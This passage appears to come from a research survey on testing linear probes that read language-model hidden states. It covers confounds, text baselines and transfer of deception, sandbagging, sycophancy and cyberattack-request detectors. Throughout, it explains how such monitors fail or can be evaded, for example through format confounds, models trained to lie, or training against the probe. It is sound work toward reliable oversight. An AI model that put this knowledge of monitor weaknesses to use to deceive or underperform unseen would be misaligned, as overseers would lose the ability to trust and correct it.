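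Text baselines are often this strong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a classifier based on word counts sorts questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with a word-count classifier applied to the models' responses. The classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

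Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark suspected tests with a sign. They noticed that the prompts in one benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so they give little weight to any readout's score on that benchmark.

Comparing a probe with a weak text classifier makes the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using word counts detects toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000. To find out how much the text could explain, researchers should train the text classifier on all the labels they have.

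### Probes on another model's states

Word counts are an easy baseline to beat because a word-count classifier doesn't represent grammar or facts about the world. A stronger baseline trains a probe to predict the same labels from a different language model's hidden states on the same text. When the label describes the target model, such as whether it will answer a question correctly, the other model's states can reflect only the text and what that model has learned, not the target's computation. The hallucination probes that worked almost as well on other models' answers already suggested that this information can be enough to predict the label.

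Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model the same questions, saved the hidden states at the end of each question, and trained probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. On factual questions, probes trained on another model's states did about as well as probes trained on the target's own states for two of the three targets. On mathematics problems, they did as well for all three.

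The result could mean that a model's states contain no special information about its own success, but it could also arise because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Any two models agreed on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems, counting shared successes and shared failures. A probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will therefore also predict fairly well whether Llama will.

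Ashuach and colleagues next tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own states gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of target and dataset, with a gap of about 5 per cent. On mathematics there was still no gap. This test favours the target's own states, because on these questions any information in the other model's states about whether that model was right leads to the wrong prediction about the target. The factual result is good evidence that the states contain some information specific to each model, but it overstates how much that information helps on ordinary questions. The same bias makes the lack of a gap on mathematics more convincing.

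### Removing the text that gives the answer away

If researchers know which words reveal the label, they can remove those words and test the probe again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports this test for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The revealing text includes system prompts (the instructions at the start of a conversation) and the model's written reasoning. After filtering, the probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

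Researchers can filter out revealing tokens in two ways. They can leave the tokens' hidden states out of the probe's input, but later states may still contain the instruction to underperform because attention copies information forward. Or they can delete the tokens before running the model, but without the instruction, the model may no longer underperform.

Testing on models trained to show the behaviour without stating it avoids both problems. On such models, the same study found that AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The sandbagging probe was close to chance when nothing in the text mentioned sandbagging. Training also changes a model's hidden states, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. The low figures are still the relevant ones for monitoring, because a monitor that reads only the text can also catch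 a model that writes that it is about to underperform.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A score that far below chance means the probes ranked nearly all the harmless requests above the malicious ones, so they could still detect a difference between the edited texts. Deleting words can create new clues as well as remove old ones.

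### Matching and regressing out known nuisances

Researchers can also hold a nuisance property constant. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this to test whether the vectors a small model uses to score tokens reflect categories of meaning. One control replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length, vector norm and type, such as lowercase words or punctuation. Another shuffles the labels only among tokens that match on these properties. If the probe does better on the real categories than on both controls, these properties cannot explain the whole result. The study uses 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

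When exact matches are scarce, researchers can subtract the nuisance instead. They describe each text by a list of features f, such as its length and format, fit a regression that predicts the hidden state from f, and keep what the regression fails to predict:

r = h − ĥ(f).

A probe trained on r cannot use anything that depends linearly on f, or any part of the concept that f predicts. If length and truth are strongly correlated in the data, removing length also removes much of the information about truth.

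### Three benchmarks and three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied this regression to an apparently perfect result. They tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). They took 250 deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive questions from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive questions from αNLI.

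A linear probe at the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of 40, and the hidden states for the three kinds formed clearly separate clusters. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so "this question requires deduction" and "this question is from LogiQA" had the same labels. A probe for the benchmark was therefore also 100 per cent accurate.

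One obvious difference between the benchmarks is the number of answer options, which is four for LogiQA and ARC questions and two for αNLI questions. Sahoo and colleagues report an accuracy of 33.3 per cent for a classifier that uses only this number, but this looks like an error. Such a classifier could identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two kinds, which would give 66.7 per cent. When only the four-option benchmarks were compared, the probe still distinguished LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so it was not relying only on the number of options.

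Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose with depth, but this could happen even if the probe detected only surface features rather than something abstract. All the prompts end with the same words, so the last token's vector at layer 0 is the same for every question. Information about the rest of the prompt, including its format, can enter that vector only in later layers.

Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the hidden states on the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. A probe on the residuals was about 33.5 per cent accurate, where chance is 33.3 per cent. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

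That conclusion is too strong, because a drop to chance was nearly inevitable. The regression is given the source benchmark, so it predicts roughly the average hidden state for that benchmark. Subtracting this prediction gives all three groups an average of zero. For logistic regression on equally sized groups, the gradient at w = 0 depends only on the differences between the group averages, so it is also zero. Since the loss has no other minimum, the best probe ignores the hidden state. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfect direction for each kind of reasoning.

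Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove a real signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. They also compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended kind 42.5 per cent of the time. Steering the model from one kind of reasoning towards another worked no better than steering it in random directions, but this test used at most 15 questions.

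The study shows that 100 per cent accuracy on these data is not evidence of separate states for different kinds of reasoning. Such states may still exist. To find out, researchers would need deductive, inductive and abductive questions in the same format and from the same source.

### Why the margin over a text baseline can mislead

One way to summarise these comparisons is to subtract the text classifier's score from the probe's and treat the difference as evidence about the model. Braun (2026) tried this in *Excess Separability* on benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. A probe is trained to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model has probably not seen. If it succeeds, the model may have seen the suspect questions before, or the two sets may just differ as texts.

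Braun's text baseline combines four kinds of features: the average of the starting token vectors, character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that another language model assigns to the text. For layer ℓ, the excess is

Δ_ℓ = (probe's accuracy at layer ℓ) − (baseline's accuracy).

A test based on the largest excess should raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of simulations without contamination, but its actual rate depended on how many features the baseline had.

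| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.530 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.988 |

Adding surface features to the baseline without adding examples makes it harder to fit and lowers its accuracy. The probe's margin over the baseline then grows even though the model has not changed. Character sequences easily produce thousands of features, so a baseline that includes them can seem thorough yet give the probe a false advantage.

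Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. Each layer gets a weight w_ℓ, and the weights add up to zero, so the baseline's accuracy cancels out. A placebo comparison then corrects for differences between texts that become easier or harder to read with depth. It splits the reference questions into two groups whose texts differ about as much as the real sets do, and fits the same probes to them. The test statistic is

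T = Σ w_ℓ (accuracy at layer ℓ − placebo accuracy at layer ℓ).

Braun judges whether T is large by shuffling the labels many times and refitting the probes each time. A drawback of the method is that a concept that is equally readable at every layer also cancels out.

The method found no contamination in real models. The popular dataset WikiMIA failed before the main test because a classifier without access to the target model could separate its two sets with about 86 per cent accuracy, so Braun gives no verdict on it. Four comparisons on better-matched texts found no contamination. Braun also tested models whose developers had deliberately put test questions into the training data. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after accounting for the uncertainty in the estimated placebo correction.

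It is therefore still unknown whether models have a readable direction for familiarity. The preprint is more useful as a warning that the size of a probe's margin over a text baseline means little unless researchers have checked how often the same procedure finds a margin when there is no real effect.

### Three controls in one study

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ran shuffled-label, random-projection and lexical controls. They probed five models for properties that affect how people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or was obliged to prevent the harm. For invented scenarios, they tested the probes on a type of scenario left out of training, so the probes could not rely on having seen the same plot. Accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90 per cent in the Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50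 per cent by chance.

Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, which is evidence against a leak. The real probes also generally beat probes that saw only a projection of the hidden states onto 64 random directions, so the result did not depend on information that almost any small set of directions would carry. Neither control tests whether vocabulary explains the result, so Yu and colleagues also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the scenario text. They report that the probes beat this classifier at most layers in the three larger models, but report no such advantage for the two smallest.

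The lexical comparison is somewhat uneven because the text classifier used only the scenario, while the probes read the hidden state after the models had reasoned in writing, just before they gave a judgment. That state could therefore reflect a sentence in which the model had written that the person acted on purpose. A text classifier given both the scenario and the reasoning would be a fairer baseline.

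### Test sets where surface features cannot help

The most convincing test uses new data with a crossed design, such as two cities each paired with two countries. "Madrid is in Spain" and "Lima is in Peru" are true, while "Madrid is in Peru" and "Lima is in Spain" are false. A linear word-count classifier adds up a fixed score for each word. If it scores "Spain" above "Peru", it ranks the two Madrid statements correctly and the two Lima statements wrongly. Likewise, scoring one city above the other ranks the statements correctly for one country and wrongly for the other. Two of the four true-false comparisons are therefore correct, and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the scores. A probe that separates these statements must use the combination of city and country.

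Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, built a set like this for models that watch video. Their probe detects whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. They paired two questions about a video with two clips from it, so that each clip contained the evidence for only one of the questions. By design, any readout that does not depend on the question, such as one based on brightness, motion or elapsed time, has an AUROC of 0.5. The probe reached 0.727 across 1,208 such groups. Changing the question while keeping the frames the same reversed the probe's prediction for 66.1 per cent of pairs.

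Crossed tests can also undermine an earlier claim. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two design to partly separate the effect of being tested from the effects of the format and genre of test questions. The probes responded mostly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and did not generalize to freely written prompts.

### When the text carries the concept

One objection to text baselines is that the text is supposed to express concepts such as sentiment. Words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" are much of what makes a film review positive or negative, so a classifier that counts them isn't exploiting an accident of the data. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar case in language models' written reasoning. Steps in which a model breaks a problem into parts use such standard phrases that a text classifier recognised them slightly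 better than a probe did.

A model could have a clear internal direction for sentiment even if word counts predicted every label, so a strong text baseline does not rule one out. But if the probe and the baseline score equally well, the probe's success is not evidence for such a direction, because a probe that only detected the words would score just as well. In that case, someone who only needs a detector could use the text classifier, which takes less compute.

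Examples with misleading words are more informative. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a readout of hidden states scored 0.97 for sentiment, while word counts scored 0.83. The paper attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording to test probes for the capabilities that a request requires. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 79 per cent accurate, compared with about 62 per cent for two stronger text baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings. A gap may appear only on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on separate evaluation sets.

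### Labels about the world and labels about the model

For labels about the world, it is more informative to compare a probe with a classifier that has access to the text but not the relevant knowledge. A classifier based on word counts is a good example when tested on held-out, crossed statements about cities, because word counts contain no geography. If a probe succeeds where this classifier fails, the knowledge probably comes from the model. A probe on another model's states is a less useful comparison here. If it does equally well, both models have learned where Madrid is, which doesn't weaken the claim about either model.

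When the label describes the model itself, such as whether it answers a question correctly, the important comparison is with a probe that predicts the same labels from another model's hidden states. Beating word counts shows only that the hidden states contain something less obvious than vocabulary. That could be how obscure the question is, which any capable model can represent. To show that a model's states contain information about its own success, its probe must outperform probes on other models' states, preferably on questions where the models' results differ.

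Some labels about the model are easier to predict from the prompt than others. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe on the hidden state just before a model starts its answer and compared the probe with four classifiers based on the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points better than the best classifier at predicting whether the answer would be correct, which is within the variation between test folds. It was 7.4 points better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and the difference on this second task was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B.

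Kazei explains the difference by noting that refusing is the model's own decision, so its late states must contain that information somewhere. Correctness also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it at all. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the refusal probe's direction corresponds closely to the word "As", so the probe was apparently predicting the first word of the reply.

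Some models may represent whether their own answers will be correct. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, probes on Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states beat the text baselines by 24.9 points at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. But these baselines use only the question, so a probe on another model's states might close part of that gap.

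## Testing the readout on new kinds of input

A crossed test set removes only the clues that researchers have thought of. In use, a readout is also applied to questions, styles and situations that nobody planned for. To prepare for this, researchers train a readout on one dataset and test it on other kinds of data. They have done this most often with readouts for truth and deception, and the scores range from perfect to far below chance.

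### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix for probes has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built one from three sets of honest and deceptive answers by Google's Gemma 3 models. In the "instructed" set, a prompt told the model to answer factual questions correctly or falsely. In the "role-play" set, the model played characters in scenarios that called for deception. The third set came from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the 4-billion-parameter model.

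| Trained on | Tested on instructed | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| MASK | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |

The diagonal gives the ordinary held-out scores, which are nearly perfect, so the labels in each dataset are linearly decodable. Each row shows how one probe does across the datasets. The role-play probe does well on all three, while each of the other two works only on the dataset it was trained on. Each column shows how hard a dataset is for probes trained on the others, and on role-play neither of those probes does better than chance.

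Transfer between two datasets can be good in one direction and poor in the other. With difference-in-means probes, the gap between the average honest and deceptive scores is the same in both directions, because it is the dot product of the same two difference vectors. But the AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary within each class of the test set. If role-play conversations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, their honest and deceptive scores can overlap despite a gap that would separate the classes in another dataset. Kumar used logistic regression, so this explanation applies only roughly.

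A score of 0.215 is worse than chance but still informative, because reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.785. Knowing to reverse the sign would require labelled MASK examples. The corresponding score is 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.147 in the 27-billion-parameter one, so a correction that works for one model could be wrong for a larger model in the same family.

High scores also need checking, because changing the subject matter does not test a readout if the confound stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports a matrix for lies about geography, science and history in which every off-diagonal cell is 1.0. But all the lies followed the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the template would produce the same matrix.

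### Missing concept, wrong direction or moved threshold

A probe may fail on a new dataset because the hidden states don't represent the concept linearly there. If so, a probe trained on that dataset with enough labels should also fail. Kumar's diagonal results, where each probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, rule this out for all three datasets.

Alternatively, the hidden states contain the information, but the original probe uses a direction that does not track it on the new data. In that case, a probe trained on the new dataset succeeds where the original fails. The negated statements and the game with allies and rivals both produced failures of this kind.

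On a new kind of text, the probe may still rank examples correctly while its threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate. Suppose scores for honest answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If every score rises by 1 on the new text, the AUROC stays the same but the false positive rate rises to 9 per cent. A few hundred examples of ordinary text from the new source are enough to detect this shift and set a new threshold, and none of them has to contain a deceptive answer.

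Researchers who report only AUROC can miss a shift in the best threshold. The selected detector in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) averages 0.906 AUROC across its test sets but only 0.701 balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes). If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.82 at an AUROC of 0.906.

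### Negated statements and concealed trades

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. Neither transferred to basic variations of its data. The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post about the work. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

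Two years later, Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025) reported much better transfer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training examples pair the same factual statement with an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe reads the hidden states at every token of the statement except the last five, so that it has to learn how the instruction changes the model's state and can't rely on whether the finished statement is true. After training on these simple examples, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complex ones, such as those in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test.

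The same probe also flagged honest answers, fiction and harmless role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, but 0.374 on MASK questions to which the model knew the answer. In one MASK question, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about a known software fault. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. It may have learned to detect a mismatch between the answer and the assigned role.

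### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a larger matrix for Llama-3.3-70B. Five of its datasets contain true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In a sixth, on sycophancy, a user who claims expertise suggests an answer to a science question, and the model lies by abandoning its original answer to agree. In the seventh, called expectation-inverted, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies.

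Each probe scored above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is below chance. This is probably because all the "honest" statements in its training data were false, so it learned in part to give falsehoods higher scores.

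A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one dataset usually fails to find it. Poor transfer between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents two separate concepts.

The success of the joint probe has limits too. Every domain in the test was also in the training data, so the result doesn't show how the probe would do on a new kind of lie. Nor does a single successful w mean that the model has a single general feature for honesty. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 if the statement is what the user asked for and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the hidden states have a direction for each, and a probe computes

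score = τ + 2c.

When the user asks for a fact, c equals τ and the score is 3τ, so true statements score higher. When the user asks for dishonesty, c and the score both equal −τ, so false statements score higher, as the inverted labels require. In the sycophancy data, the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples, so c is constant and only τ separates them. The probe gets all three cases right by combining two features. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of more specific ones.

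Training a model as a chat assistant also affects how well probes transfer to new kinds of input. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works on one version of a model therefore needs retesting after the model is trained further, even if the test data stay the same.

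### When two probes point the same way

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine between their weight vectors, but this can be misleading. Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero even between probes that transferred almost perfectly. They replaced the ordinary cosine with

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This Mahalanobis cosine counts a direction only to the extent that hidden states vary along it.

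For example, let w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10), and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, so the probes look like opposites. The Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

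The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates the test set well and probe A gives similar scores, A will separate it too, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Researchers need labels for the new dataset to train a probe on it before they can compute this correlation, so they can use it to help explain a transfer failure but not to predict one.

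### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. Their 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a member of the ruling party in *1984*. Three models produced 8,916 responses, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant. A Ptolemaic astronomer, for instance, denies that the Earth travels around the Sun, while the assistant confirms it.

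Every false answer in this dataset follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples.

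| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
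| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that look reliable with the original prompts fall below chance when the prompt is the same for both answers. All five older probes in the table fall below chance when the true answer breaks the formatting rule. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that these probes respond strongly to whether the model is following instructions. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually follow instructions too.

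That explanation is incomplete, and other confounds must be involved. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt has the worst score on the formatting test but does well under the shared persona prompt, even though the true answer goes against what the prompt asks for in both tests. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

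The new probe is also trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. In a third of its examples, the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, but the labels are still based on the facts, which separates truth from obedience. The perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that confound. The personas are a fairer test because the training data contained none, and the probe scored at least 0.900 on them across all three models.

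Whether a model is lying when it says something false in character is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by this definition, although it may correctly detect something else about the model.

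### A few components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of a probe's input that generalizes to new datasets. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play deception and tested them on three other datasets. A probe on the full hidden state scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 on its written reports about such trades, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

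They then computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play states. Probes restricted to these components and trained on each new dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The components therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had weighted the wrong directions.

To find better components, Yoo and Skapars added them one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights only to role-play data. With an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset, these probes nearly matched probes trained on the new data. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the written reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on underperformance.

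This search requires labels from the new dataset, so its scores are an upper limit on what selection could achieve without them. A probe restricted to the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as poorly as the original. Yoo and Skapars next had a language model describe each component from its most extreme role-play examples and rate how likely that component was to generalise. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the written reports but only 0.662 on underperformance. This method needs no labels from the new datasets, but the evidence so far comes from only one model and one training set.

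### One direction, several directions or a spectrum

Some researchers think that a model has one general direction for truth or deception, and that failures come from poor training data. The detector in *The Geometry of Lies* supports this view, with an average transfer AUROC of 0.922 across six datasets. Its training data determines only its sign, and every training set gives the same sign, so the choice of set hardly matters. Von Klinski and colleagues' results also fit this view, since better examples of the same simple facts produced a much more robust probe.

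Natarajan and colleagues argue instead that deception comes in several kinds and needs several probes. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as concealment, exaggeration and bluffing, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the original instruction pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on validation data, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

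The last figure is too optimistic, because they chose each probe by its score on the test data. When they chose the best of the 16 probes on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. But these differences don't necessarily reflect different kinds of deception. The wording of the instruction pair explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, and Noël's experiment on announced tests showed that new wording alone can change a direction a lot.

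Ying and colleagues report that some directions are general, some are specific to one domain, and others work for only some domains. They found these by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the data. Training on all domains together gave five perpendicular directions that each worked across the domains. After they removed these and the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, new probes still worked on the domain they were trained on but were close to chance on the others.

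The spectrum view fits the published matrices best, but partly because it rules out so few results. Under it, good transfer counts as evidence for a general direction, and poor transfer as a possible sign that the probe found a specific one. The disagreement matters less to someone building a detector, because none of the three views guarantees that a probe will work on a kind of deception missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible and still expecting gaps.

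Some of the improvement attributed to varied training data can also come from other changes. Kumar's probe for instructed lies fell to an average AUROC of 0.485 on the largest Gemma 3 model when the model wrote in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm. A probe trained with four added styles scored 0.983 on four unseen styles. But Kumar had also switched to a different layer, and a probe at that layer scored 0.921 without the added styles.

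A lie detector can miss deception because of how its target is defined. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss. Performance also depends on how the lying arises. *Did you lie* reports that detectors improve with model capability when a prompt asks for a lie, but that every detector based on hidden states does much worse when training has taught the model to lie. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe's signal may become unreliable if a model is trained against it.

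### From short prompts to very long ones

A probe can fail on longer inputs even if the concept stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and single conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request could appear before, after or between entire code repositories.

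| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on ordinary long prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention pooling | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short request, and so does attention pooling once the prompt is long enough. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 revealing tokens 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. The revealing tokens receive 94 per cent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2 per cent in a prompt of 900,000, because there are far more ordinary tokens.

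Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold and errors are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so about 59 per cent of the time. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence. All the attention probes first pass the hidden states through a small neural network, so they are not linear probes.

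Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Even with pooling, the selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by sending the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of prompts, to a language model to classify, although the margins of error were wide. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

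### How many alarms are correct

A change in how common the target is can make a readout much less useful even if its recall and false positive rate stay exactly the same. If a share π of answers is deceptive, and the readout has recall r and false positive rate f, the share of its alarms that are correct is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

If 1 per cent of 10,000 answers are deceptive, a readout with 70 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false positive rate flags 70 of the 100 deceptive answers and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 70 of the 1,060 flagged answers, or 6.6 per cent, are deceptive. On a benchmark in which half the answers are deceptive, 87.5 per cent of the answers it flags would be deceptive.

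The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent for half the alarms to be correct at 1 per cent prevalence and the same recall. To measure a rate that low, researchers need thousands of ordinary examples from the setting where they will use the readout, because 1,000 honest answers would produce only about seven false alarms. To account for the rarity of attacks, Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. This reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

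## Testing whether the model uses what the readout finds

A readout can pass all the earlier tests and still find information that the model never uses. To test whether a model's answers depend on its internal estimate of what is true, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and measure the effect on its output.

### Properties that a model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could detect a property that was no use to the model in its training task. They trained small neural networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one network design, the probe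 was 82.8 per cent accurate on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent accurate on a network trained on an equally large sample of the full data, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings while the letter "c" appeared elsewhere at random. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, and did better on larger networks. These networks are older and much smaller than current language models, but a larger hidden state has more room for information the task does not require.

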